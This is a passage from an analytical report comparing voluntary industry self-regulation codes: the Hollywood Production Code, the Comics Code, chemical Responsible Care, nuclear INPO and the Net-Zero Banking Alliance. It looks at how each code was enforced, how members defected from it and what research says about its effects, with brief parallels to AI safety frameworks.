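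On 6 December 1955 the association's board upheld the refusal of a seal and declined to change the rule on drugs. United Artists resigned from the association the next day. Loew's and other large chains showed the film anyway. The Legion of Decency called it "morally objectionable in part for all", a milder verdict than it had given any earlier film the code office had rejected. The Church's boycott had helped make the code enforceable in 1934, but the Church was now less strict than the code. United Artists later described the film's box office results as "spectacular". TCM mentions the risk of a fine but does not report that one was paid.

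The association set up a committee to review the code in January 1956. The New York Times reported that a major reason was that the big theater chains had, for the first time, refused to respect a ban. In December the board replaced the absolute ban on drugs with a list of conditions. The film received its seal in 1961, when United Artists wanted to reissue it and sell it to television.

### What the 1956 revision changed

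| Subject | Before December 1956 | From December 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Banned, except under the looser rule of 1946 to 1951 | Allowed, if the film meets six conditions |
| Abortion | Listed as an improper subject from 1951 | Allowed only as a suggestion, and only if the film condemns it; characters may not use the word |
| Prostitution | Films could not deal with "white slavery" | Allowed without detail and in contrast to proper behaviour |
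| Childbirth | Banned, even in silhouette | Allowed with discretion |
| Sex between black and white characters | Banned | Not mentioned |
| Homosexuality, under the heading "sex perversion" | Banned | Banned until October 1961, then allowed with "restraint and care" |

Martin Quigley, who had helped negotiate the 1934 enforcement deal, argued in *The Code Revision* (1956) that the board had tightened the code in every vital respect and had dropped only policy rules that invited ridicule. The revision did add a section on brutality, a rule against inciting bigotry and stricter wording on rape and adultery. But most of the tightening affected subjects that the code already restricted, and the revision also allowed whole subjects that the code had excluded. A week earlier, Quigley's own magazine, Motion Picture Herald, had listed seven of these subjects in *Revision of Production Code Is Approved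 by Board of MPAA* (1956).

That list included mercy killing, which The Exhibitor's *MPAA Board Revises Film Production Code* (1956) described as newly prohibited. The Code's text barred films from making mercy killing seem right, but not from showing it. Both trade papers' readings of that sentence were defensible.

The new conditions on drugs left plenty of room for judgement. One prohibited any suggestion that an addict could break the habit quickly or easily. In *The Man with the Golden Arm*, Frank Sinatra's character recovers after a few terrible days in a friend's apartment, and several critics complained that this was unrealistic and possibly harmful. The code office still gave the film a seal in 1961.

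The board did not change the appeals procedure, although its committee had considered adding independent producers and theatre owners to the appeals body. The director Robert Aldrich complained that independents still had to submit to their major competitors, who by then made only half the films. The same objection had appeared in the government monograph in 1940.

### From bans to age ratings

The association issued a heavily rewritten code in September 1966. Two years later it replaced the code's bans with age ratings, which ran from G for general audiences to X for films that children could not attend. Films with any rating except X still received the association's seal. This system let the industry keep a subject from children without keeping it from adults too.

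The original code discussed adults-only films but called limiting a general theatre to adults "only partially effective". The studios also had a commercial reason to avoid such films. Koppes explains that they had borrowed heavily to build their theatres and needed the largest possible audience to fill them. That reason became much weaker after they lost the theatres.

Ratings shifted enforcement from the code office to parents and ticket sellers, who did not always enforce them. Respress's early study, *The New Motion Picture Rating Code and Its Effects on Teenage Audiences*, used interviews and questionnaires. It found that teenagers had no trouble getting into restricted films and that only about 30 percent of parents used the ratings to choose films for their teenagers.

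### The Comics Code

Comic book publishers adopted their code in 1954, after Senate hearings on juvenile delinquency and a popular book in which the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comics for harming children. Publishers submitted their comics to the Comics Code Authority before publication, and approved issues carried its seal on the cover. Many distributors refused to handle comics without the seal, which enforced the code much as the studio-owned theatres had in film.

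The Comics Code did not mention drugs, but its administrators treated them as forbidden under a general clause against anything contrary to the code's spirit. The federal health department asked Marvel for a story about the dangers of drugs, and the writer Stan Lee put one into *The Amazing Spider-Man*. The Comics Code Authority refused to give the story its seal, so Marvel published it without the seal in three issues dated May to July 1971. The issues sold well, and Marvel suffered no serious penalty.

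The publishers revised the code that same year to allow stories about drug addiction if they presented it as a vicious habit. Marvel's rival DC soon published such a story with the seal, about a young superhero addicted to heroin. The earlier code had no clause on drugs, so the revision made it longer, and someone who compared only the lists of banned subjects would not see that a drug ban had been removed.

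The publishers had already begun to loosen the Comics Code when Marvel defied it. On 28 January 1971 they agreed to allow sympathetic criminals and corrupt officials, within limits. Marvel's Spider-Man issues probably sped up one part of this revision.

The publishers loosened the code again in 1989. By then specialist comic shops, which did not require the code's seal, were selling a large share of comics. Marvel left in 2001 and set up its own ratings. DC and Archie, the last major members, left in early 2011, and the code ended because nobody was using it.

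### Defiance without a penalty

In both drug cases, a member openly broke a rule, no serious penalty followed, and the industry rewrote the rule. A plausible explanation is that once one member profits from a forbidden subject, only those who still obey the rule lose money because of it. They can punish the member who broke it or give up the rule, and by 1955 the studios had lost the theatres they needed to punish United Artists. *The French Line* fits this explanation, since RKO did face a penalty and the 1956 revision kept the ban on indecent dancing under a different heading.

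*The Moon Is Blue* fits this pattern less well. It made millions without a seal, but the board waited three years to revise the code and still kept the rule that seduction was never a proper subject for comedy. A category can also be removed without anyone defying it. None of these films broke the ban on interracial relationships, which the board dropped in 1956, and OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework without any known breach.

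Defiance was probably only part of the cause, even in the drug cases. Geoffrey Shurlock, Breen's successor, already wanted to end the drug ban and had hoped Preminger's film would persuade the board. By January 1954, the producer Samuel Goldwyn had called for a revision of the code. Falling attendance would have put pressure on the studios even if every member had obeyed. The known cases are also a biased sample, because histories are less likely to mention a film that broke a rule and changed nothing.

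The sequence also doesn't show whether a rule was worth keeping. The ban on interracial relationships was racist, and removing it was plainly a gain. The drug bans had a better purpose, but they blocked stories that served it. Variety's reviewer called *The Man with the Golden Arm* a powerful condemnation of narcotics, and the Authority rejected the Spider-Man story even though the government had requested it as a warning to children.

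## Safety codes in the chemical and nuclear industries

Hollywood's Production Code weakened after the studios lost the theatres that had enforced it. The American chemical industry had no comparable means of enforcement when it adopted a safety code in 1988. Companies graded their own progress, and in the first decade the trade association expelled no company for falling behind. The nuclear power industry had set up a much tougher system in 1979, with inspectors and confidential grades, backed by a federal agency that could close a plant. Its insurer later charged more to cover badly run plants. Each industry acted after an accident had damaged the reputation of all its companies, so comparing the two helps show how much sanctions matter.

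### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched a safety programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in 1988. The American companies wanted to win back public confidence and expected stricter regulation, according to a draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*.

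King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite polls in which favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. A company with a perfect safety record could therefore suffer for a competitor's accident.

Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. They covered pollution, the safety of chemical processes, workers' health, emergency planning, transport and the later use of products. Every member of the association had to adopt them.

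The codes specified which activities companies had to carry out but not what results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy it by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed itself once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association had a policy of expelling companies that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. One board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may go in punishing one another. The association relied instead on meetings where good performers could advise or embarrass poor ones.

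In 1992 a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, telephoned 192 member facilities and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58 percent responded and that 17 percent of those, or about 19 facilities, answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced a voluntary review by industry peers, but the reviewers did not measure emissions or look for legal violations. When the campaigners repeated their test in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to provide the required information.

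### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox tested the programme using a federal database in which plants must report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, including three years before the programme took effect. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large companies that owned about a third of the facilities.

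King and Lenox weighted each chemical's emissions by toxicity, because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size in a given line of business, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that level. They compared how members' and non-members' scores changed from year to year.

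Members started out dirtier than other companies of their size and type, and they improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was 0.045 points a year at the firm level, where the standard deviation of annual changes was about 0.4. This effect is small, but the programme was meant to speed up improvement.

When King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between firms that their data did not capture, the estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant. This version of the test relies only on companies that joined or left the programme during the period, and there were few of them. King and Lenox therefore had good reason to doubt that the programme had made members improve faster, but much weaker reason to think that it had slowed their improvement.

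The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, the average non-member's yearly reduction increased by about 11 percentage points, while the average member's increased by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps because it drew critics' attention to the companies outside it.

Another, less damning possibility is that members reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. King and Lenox used only chemicals that had been on the federal list throughout, which reduces problems with the data but can't rule out this difference in reporting.

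### Free-riding and the entry of dirtier firms

Suppose a member of Responsible Care needs a $10 million filter to meet the spirit of the pollution code. If it buys the filter, it pays the whole bill, but every chemical company benefits from the industry's better reputation. If it doesn't, it can still say it belongs to Responsible Care, and the association is unlikely to find out or do anything about it. Every other member faces the same choice. Lenox (2004) adds in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails.

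A shared code can reduce the pressure on a careless company. Without one, companies would respond to criticism differently, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. King and Lenox argue that a common code can be a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike. After an accident, a company can also cite its membership as evidence that it was following accepted practice.

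A code without entry requirements may attract heavy polluters, because they have more to fear from lawsuits, inspections and campaigners than clean companies do, and so gain more from a respectable label. Economists call this adverse selection. If enough polluters join, clean companies have less reason to stay.

The evidence only partly supports adverse selection. Companies that joined after 1990 were dirtier than those that stayed out, but similar to existing members. King and Lenox found no rush of dirty companies into the programme and no sign that clean ones were leaving. Most members had belonged to the association before it made Responsible Care compulsory, so the code cannot have attracted them. Adverse selection may help explain why members were dirtier, but free-riding better explains why they did not improve faster after joining.

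Companies also seem to have benefited financially from free-riding on Responsible Care. Before the programme, an accident at one chemical company lowered the share prices of others with related operations. Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* reports research by Andrew King and colleagues which found that these losses became much smaller once the programme had begun. King called it a success "from a financial perspective". The code apparently reassured investors even though it had not made its members any cleaner, and a company could benefit whether or not it had implemented it.

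### More pollution, fewer accidents

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, returned to the question using data from 1988 to 2001 on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms. They wanted to address a weakness in the earlier comparison. Companies had chosen whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways that also affected pollution. For instance, if companies whose pollution was hard to reduce joined to learn from others, members would look bad even if the programme was helping them.

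To solve this, they looked for influences that made a company more likely to join but did not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure to clean up a Dow plant in New Jersey makes membership cheaper or more useful for the whole company, but should not directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. If pollution at plants like the one in Louisiana changes when such pressure makes membership more likely, the programme is a plausible cause. The method fails if Dow copies New Jersey's new technology in Louisiana, so Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks for such problems.

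They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution intensity, which adjusts for how much a plant produces, rose by 15.1 percent. The average plant in the sample was cutting its pollution by about 4 percent a year, so membership cancelled out nearly four years of normal progress. Like King and Lenox's study, this contradicts the industry's claim that the programme reduced pollution, but King and Lenox did not conclude that the programme did harm.

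The same two researchers found nearly the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69.3 percent reduction. Slides from an earlier presentation of the research, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, define a reportable accident as one that kills at least one person or puts three in hospital.

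The size of this benefit is uncertain. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimated reduction fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15 percent if the underlying accident rate was the same. They calculated that even this smaller reduction would save $180 million a year.

The findings on pollution and accidents can both be true. An explosion kills a company's own workers, destroys its equipment and stops production, so the company has good reason to follow sensible advice on preventing one. Lawful pollution mostly harms other people, and a company saves money by ignoring advice on reducing it. Li and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why safety might not depend on outside enforcement. A code without sanctions may therefore be useful when it explains how to do something companies already want to do,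 but it is much less likely to make them spend money for someone else's benefit.

*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, cites research attributing Responsible Care's success to pressure from executives of leading firms on their less careful counterparts. Executives may have applied such pressure over accidents, but any such pressure over pollution was too weak to show up in the emissions data.

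### What outside certification added

By 2002 the original programme was also becoming redundant. Laws and regulations covered 75 percent of the activities it required, up from 13 percent in 1988, according to Vidovic and colleagues' draft. A company could therefore no longer distinguish itself by following the code.

In June 2002 the association approved a much stricter rule, which required every member to hire an independent, accredited firm to audit its headquarters and plants and certify its management system. The rule took effect in 2005. Members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audit and had to renew the certificate every three years.

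The academic criticism may have contributed to the change. When *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) covered Lenox's research, the industry replied that it had already replaced its old codes and added a security programme with outside verification. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King later cited a federal report that credited the research with a direct role in improving the programme.

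Later studies tested whether certification worked by comparing changes in emissions at members' and non-members' plants. If emissions fell by 20 percent in both groups after 2005, for example, the studies would not attribute the decline to certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) applied this method to 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions.

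Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 facilities over the same period and found that certification had no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents either. Neither study proves that the effect was zero, and serious accidents are so rare that a modest improvement would be hard to detect. Still, critics had blamed the programme's failures on a lack of outside checks, and adding those checks made no measurable difference.

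One likely reason is that a certificate confirms only that a company has a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress. It does not limit emissions, so a heavy polluter with modest goals and tidy records could pass. Some AI safety frameworks have the same weakness.

Most of the programme's reduction in accidents may have come before audits began. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues applied a model similar to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's to data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents from membership. They suggested that the early members had gained the most, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

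### How the nuclear operators' institute works

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called for strict federal standards but also told the industry to set and police its own. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, a nonprofit whose board consists mainly of utility chief executives.

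The fullest history is *Hostages of Each Other* by Joseph Rees, a political scientist who conducted well over 100 interviews. Rees writes that before the accident, the industry was fragmented and each utility kept to itself. As the title suggests, the utilities learned from the accident that one badly run plant could turn the public and the government against all the others, however well run.

The oil spill commission studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling, and *Changing Business as Usual* describes INPO's methods as of 2010. At the time, 26 utilities operated 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years.

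An inspection team has about 20 members. Roughly a third are permanent INPO staff, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. Nobody inspects their own employer. The team spends about two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site and a week or more writing and reviewing its report. It examines maintenance, engineering and training, and watches operators respond to simulated emergencies. The plant must then explain how it will fix each problem.

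INPO also gives each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 percent of sites receive a 1 and another 40 to 50 percent a 2. A 5 means the site has operational problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s.

The grades matter because INPO reveals them at its annual conference. In a private room, its president tells the chief executives the grade of every site, and any executive whose plant received a 4 must explain it to the others on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO names and congratulates only the sites that earned a 1. The executives have a direct interest in helping the poor performers and may offer to lend them staff.

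Owners also pay higher insurance premiums for sites with worse grades. They insure themselves against damage and lost power through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, whose staff may read the grades at INPO's office but may not copy them. The company also requires each owner to belong to INPO or show how it will obtain equivalent oversight. No owner had tried to leave INPO by 2010, and the commission expected that the insurer's board would quickly discuss cancelling the coverage of any owner that did.

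The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, backs up this system. It does its own inspections and can order a plant to close. INPO meets with the NRC four times a year to discuss general trends. It normally keeps the results for individual plants confidential, but it tells the NRC if it finds serious problems at a plant.

INPO can hire good inspectors because it matches industry salaries, which a government agency usually cannot do. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, and each utility paid a share based on the number of reactors it owned.

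### Peach Bottom

INPO's authority was still uncertain in December 1984, when its inspectors began reporting pervasive safety problems at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. Some employees were sleeping on the job. According to the oil spill commission, INPO was dissatisfied with the company's response and followed up with more inspections, meetings and letters.

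According to a timeline by TMIA, a local group that campaigns on nuclear safety, INPO listed 431 shortcomings after its 1985 inspection, 141 of them involving staff performance. The timeline also records that in January 1986 INPO's president, Zack Pate, told the utility's chairman that standards were "unacceptably low" and would not improve until the chairman personally acknowledged the need for change.

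The NRC gave conflicting assessments of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in 1986. In its annual report that June, the NRC described the plant's operators as "well qualified individuals with a positive attitude" toward nuclear safety. The same month it fined the company $200,000 over errors in handling control rods, and in July it told a congressional committee that the plant was one of the ten most hazardous in the country.

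On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. Operators had been sleeping, playing video games and having paper-ball fights on duty. According to the oil spill commission, INPO's concerns prompted the order. King and Lenox similarly note that INPO had twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC, and that one of those cases ended in a shutdown.

The company still resisted replacing its managers. INPO returned in October 1987 and found little evidence that anyone in charge had been held accountable for the plant's condition. In one control room, 22 of the 23 technical drawings it checked were out of date. When the company proposed a reorganisation, Pate objected that the managers who had been ineffective for years still held most of the important jobs. A panel of industry experts that INPO convened also condemned the recovery plan.

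The utility's president resigned in February 1988, and its chairman and chief executive retired in April. The NRC approved a restart a year later. According to a company spokesman, the shutdown had by then cost about $300 million, compared with the $1.25 million fine the NRC had proposed. Rees found that after Peach Bottom, other utilities understood that INPO had a great deal of power.

Events at Peach Bottom suggest that INPO needed the NRC, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", to get the company to change enough. INPO warned the company for more than two years while the reactors kept running, but neither its letters nor the opinion of other executives produced enough change. Once the NRC had closed the plant, the company was losing millions of dollars a month and needed permission to reopen, which made INPO's criticism much harder to ignore.

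But INPO probably achieved something the NRC would have found difficult on its own. A federal agency can require safer operation, but it can't easily tell a private company that its leaders should go without awkwardness. Other utilities could say so with more authority because they ran similar plants and would share the consequences of a disaster.

### Objections to the nuclear model

Secrecy is the most obvious problem. INPO shares lessons across the industry without naming the plants involved, and people who live near a reactor cannot look up its grade. After the Peach Bottom shutdown, the governor of Pennsylvania spent months asking Philadelphia Electric for information, and in September 1988 he ordered the company and INPO to release their files. The company appealed, and the state got access by agreement in February 1989, 23 months after the shutdown and less than two months before the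 NRC approved the restart.

There is a reasonable case for confidentiality. Operators may be more willing to admit mistakes to a visiting colleague if the conversation stays private, and executives may be more candid with one another in a closed meeting. But the public must then trust INPO to report serious problems and the NRC to act on them.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has sometimes faulted INPO and the NRC for not inspecting plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, accused the NRC of giving way to the companies it regulated. The group calculated that since 1984 the NRC had closed 33 of 62 high-priority safety issues without requiring any improvement.

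That figure does not prove the accusation, since further study may have shown that some of the issues were less serious than the agency had feared. The criticism still matters for judging INPO, because INPO's threat to inform the regulator is effective only if the regulator is willing to act.

It is also hard to show that INPO made plants safer. The oil spill commission reports that emergency reactor shutdowns became much less frequent and that radiation accident rates fell by a factor of six from their 1980s level. But every American operator has been a member since INPO began, according to a document on the NRC's website, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger noted that this problem affects codes in concentrated industries generally.

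Three Mile Island also led to more federal regulation and tougher enforcement, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes. Operators had a commercial motive to improve as well, since a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly cannot sell electricity. INPO may have helped plants respond to these pressures, but nobody can say how much of the improvement would have happened without it.

There is better evidence about the effects of Responsible Care than about those of INPO. Responsible Care had weak enforcement, but researchers were able to use public emissions data to find that it was failing to reduce pollution. INPO has much stronger enforcement, but its results are largely secret and there is no comparison group. Peach Bottom is good evidence that INPO could help force out a utility's leaders, but one case can't establish INPO's average effect on safety.

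### Conditions in the two industries

| Condition | Chemicals in the 1990s | Nuclear power in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | About 1,500, of which 130 to 160 were members | 26 utilities, all members |
| Shared reputation | One company's accident lowered others' share prices | One company's accident could threaten the whole industry |
| Inspection | Self-assessment, with voluntary peer review from 1996 | Peers and permanent staff, every two years |
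| Cost of leaving | Loss of membership in a trade association | Possible loss of insurance |
| Role of government | Enforced environmental law separately from the code | Could close a plant after INPO reported serious problems |

Shared reputation cannot explain the difference, because both industries had it. It gave companies a reason to write a code, but in the chemical industry it did not give each company enough reason to follow the code.

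The number of companies probably mattered more. Twenty-six chief executives can meet in one room and remember whose plant did badly last year. That would be much harder with 160 chemical companies, and another 1,300 or so chemical firms were outside the programme. Nuclear plants are also more alike than chemical plants, which make anything from industrial gases to synthetic fibres, so an experienced reactor operator can judge another company's reactor.

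Leaving a safety program was also much easier in chemicals than in nuclear power. A company that gave up Responsible Care lost its place in the association but could go on making and selling chemicals outside it, as most of the industry already did. A nuclear operator that left INPO would have had to convince its insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere. The insurer could impose this condition before any accident happened, and without asking competitors to punish one another directly.

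INPO's independence from lobbying may have helped too. The chemical association originally existed to protect its members from harmful regulation, and it remained committed to keeping outsiders from interfering in the industry. The oil spill commission thought a similar conflict of interest disqualified the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobbying group, from policing drilling safety, and recommended a separate body.

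The nuclear industry had another advantage that would be difficult to reproduce. King and Lenox note that government regulation reduced competition between utilities, so a company that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers to one that spent less. Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies, but they compete intensely. Even the nuclear system came under strain when electricity markets began to open up. In a speech to INPO, the NRC described deregulation and competition as a test for both organisations.

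## The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance ran a voluntary climate code, which its 43 founding banks launched with the United Nations in April 2021. At its peak, it had 144 members in 44 countries, with 41 percent of the world's banking assets. A bank could leave with only a week's notice, whereas a nuclear operator that left its industry's institute risked losing its insurance. The alliance tightened its rules in 2024, loosened them in April 2025 and closed that October.

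### What members promised

Banks' offices emit little compared with the power stations and oil companies that banks finance. In the Net-Zero Banking Alliance's *Commitment Statement* (2021), members promised to bring the emissions from their lending and investments to net zero by 2050, in line with limiting warming to 1.5°C. They also promised to set interim targets for 2030 or sooner and to report on them every year.

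The alliance's guidelines gave each bank 18 months to set its first targets and another 18 months to set targets for all or most of nine high-emitting sectors, including coal, oil and gas, power generation and steel. Each bank chose its own targets and could aim to cut either total emissions or emissions per unit of output. A bank with a per-unit target could report progress even if total emissions rose. For example, if the power companies it financed cut their emissions per kilowatt-hour by 30 percent but doubled their output, their total emissions would rise by 40 percent.

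The guidelines applied on a "comply or explain" basis, so a bank that did not follow a rule could give its reasons instead. Members also said they were making the commitment "with the expectation that governments will follow through" on their own climate promises. Unlike the competitor clauses in AI frameworks, which refer to rivals, this statement referred to governments. It did not formally release a bank from any obligation.

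### What happened to a bank that fell short

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance's *Governance arrangements* (2023) put a steering group of 12 banks and one UN representative in charge, with a UN office as the secretariat. All members voted on changes to the guidelines, with one vote per bank. At least half the members had to take part, and two thirds of the votes cast had to be in favour. The largest banks could not block a change by themselves, but they could threaten to leave.

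The secretariat checked whether each bank had set acceptable targets on time. Under the alliance's published procedure, a late bank could ask for an extension, normally of no more than 12 months, while the website listed it as "awaiting targets". The steering group could then declare the bank "inactive" for up to six months before reinstating it or removing its name from the list. Together with the original 18 months for setting targets, these periods would let a bank stay for three years without an acceptable target.

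That procedure covered banks that failed to set targets. It had no steps for a bank that set a good target and then missed it, although the steering group had a general power to remove banks that consistently failed to meet their commitment. The alliance closed five years before the main deadline of 2030, so it never had to decide how to use that power on a large bank that missed its target.

### How the code tightened

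The first serious dispute came in 2022, when Race to Zero, a UN-backed campaign that accredited the alliance, proposed binding limits on fossil fuel finance. American Banker's *Wall Street's CO2 agenda drives green bank GLS to quit alliance* reports that JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Bank of America threatened to leave if the limits were enforced. GFANZ, the umbrella group for climate alliances in finance, then loosened its ties with Race to Zero. GLS, a small German ethical bank, left in early 2023, complaining that many members still had no adequate approach to their climate impact.

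The alliance nevertheless tightened its rules. In March 2024, it announced that members had voted to include capital markets work in their targets (Net-Zero Banking Alliance, 2024). Until then, a bank had to count the resulting emissions if it lent an oil company $1 billion, but not if it arranged a $1 billion bond sale for the same company. Capital markets work is the largest source of some banks' attributable emissions. The *Guidelines for Climate Target Setting for Banks* (2024) gave members until 1 November 2025 to include this work and kept the 1.5°C limit.

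This text was already a compromise. People familiar with the drafting said the alliance hoped it would prevent departures (BusinessLIVE, *UN-backed bank group seeks to avoid departures with new climate guidelines*, 2024). Bank of America and Citigroup sat on the steering group that wrote it, and both left the alliance within ten months. Three of the greener members, Triodos, Amalgamated Bank and Ecology Building Society, complained that the wording gave banks too much leeway.

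### The exits

The dates below come mainly from ESG Dive (2025), Insurance Journal (2025) and *Tracking the Net Zero Banking Alliance*, an archive kept by the campaign group BankTrack.

| Date | Who left | Position of those who stayed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 December 2024 | Goldman Sachs | The next American bank to leave would not be the first |
| By 31 December | Wells Fargo, Bank of America, Citigroup | The steering group had lost two of its American banks |
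| Early January 2025 | Morgan Stanley, then JPMorgan Chase on 7 January | Only three small American banks remained |
| 17 to 31 January | Bank of Montreal, CIBC, National Bank of Canada, TD, Scotiabank, Royal Bank of Canada | No major American or Canadian bank remained |
| Early 2025 | Macquarie and five other Australian and Japanese banks | Just over 120 members remained, mostly without large rivals from outside Europe |
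| 15 April | Triodos, in protest at looser rules | The alliance had lost one of its strictest members |
| 11 July | HSBC | Other large European banks had a precedent |
| 1 August | Barclays | Two of Britain's largest banks had gone |
| Early August | UBS | The alliance began planning to end membership |

Republican state officials had investigated all six American banks, alleging that the alliance's pledges amounted to an agreement to steer lending towards net zero and so broke antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The alliance's documents stated that every bank set its targets independently. That wording was a sensible legal defence, but it limited what the alliance could demand. The American chemical association had faced a similar problem when it considered punishing members of Responsible Care.

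Membership gave a bank a common standard and other banks to share criticism with. Each exit reduced both benefits, while the remaining banks' legal exposure stayed the same or grew, since investigators had fewer banks left to pursue. Leaving also became less embarrassing. UBS said it was leaving "like a number of our global peers", according to National Sustainability News' *NZBA suffers another defection*. *Net Zero Banking Alliance* (2025), a commentary on credit risk, similarly observed that HSBC's departure made it easier for Barclays to leave.

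Even after leaving, a bank could take part in related work. GTR's *Six big US banks pull out of Net Zero Banking Alliance* reports that GFANZ stopped requiring participants to belong to one of its alliances. The chief executives of Bank of America and Citigroup, who helped to set GFANZ's strategy, could therefore remain involved.

It is unclear how much the exits caused one another. The banks that left in December and January could plausibly have been responding independently to the same political threat. That explanation fits HSBC, Barclays and UBS less well, because they waited another six months and then left within about four weeks of each other.

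### The vote of April 2025

The remaining members tried to stop the departures by loosening the Net-Zero Banking Alliance's requirements. Its *Guidance for Climate Target Setting for Banks* (2025) replaced the 2024 guidelines on 15 April.

| Clause | Version 2, 2024 | Version 3, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Force of the main rules | Mandatory, on a comply-or-explain basis | Recommended |
| Warming limit | 1.5°C | "Well below 2°C, striving for 1.5°C" |
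| Interim targets | For 2030 or sooner | For 2030 or five years ahead, whichever is later |
| Capital markets work | Include by 1 November 2025 | Should be included, with no deadline |
| Outside assurance of progress reports | Encouraged | Recommended |

Version 2 had never strictly required banks to comply, so Version 3's change from "shall" to "should" mainly removed the duty to explain. This was a significant loss because that duty was most of what the alliance could enforce. Version 3 also cancelled the capital markets deadline six and a half months before it arrived, so the main tightening of 2024 never became compulsory. Version 3's wording on outside assurance was slightly stronger than Version 2's.

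The chair told The Banker that 90 percent of members supported the changes and hoped more banks would now join, according to GTR's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals*. The ballot was secret, so outsiders cannot tell which banks wanted easier rules for themselves and which wanted to keep large members from leaving. Triodos left the same day because it thought the new rules were too weak, and HSBC left three months later despite the changes.

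On 27 August, the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (2025) suspended its activities and asked its members to vote on ending membership and providing only guidance. On 3 October it announced that they had agreed and that it would close immediately. Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) linked the closure to the mass departures and the antitrust allegations. Banks could still use the guidance, but they no longer had a commitment to each other.

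### Whether members lent differently

The best evidence comes from *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024), which uses European Central Bank loan records to study 331 euro-area banking groups between 2018 and 2023. Of these, 34 had joined the alliance. Members had average assets of €446 billion, compared with about €30 billion for the other banks. Before the alliance existed, the members also had a larger share of their loans in mining, which in this study includes coal, oil and gas.

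Sastry and colleagues measured how each member's lending changed after it joined, and compared the change in the sectors it had promised to clean up with the change in other sectors. Lending to steelmakers may fall just because steelmakers want to borrow less, so the study also compared this difference with the same difference at banks outside the alliance. Its preferred test used only companies that borrowed from several banks, so that it could compare loans to the same company in the same year.

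They found no sign that members had moved their money. The results rule out cuts of more than 2.7 percent in lending to the targeted sectors and more than 4 percent in worldwide lending to mining. Compared with other banks, members became 3 percentage points more likely to take on a new borrower in a targeted sector and only 0.9 points more likely to stop lending to an existing one. Members also did not significantly increase their project finance for renewable power.

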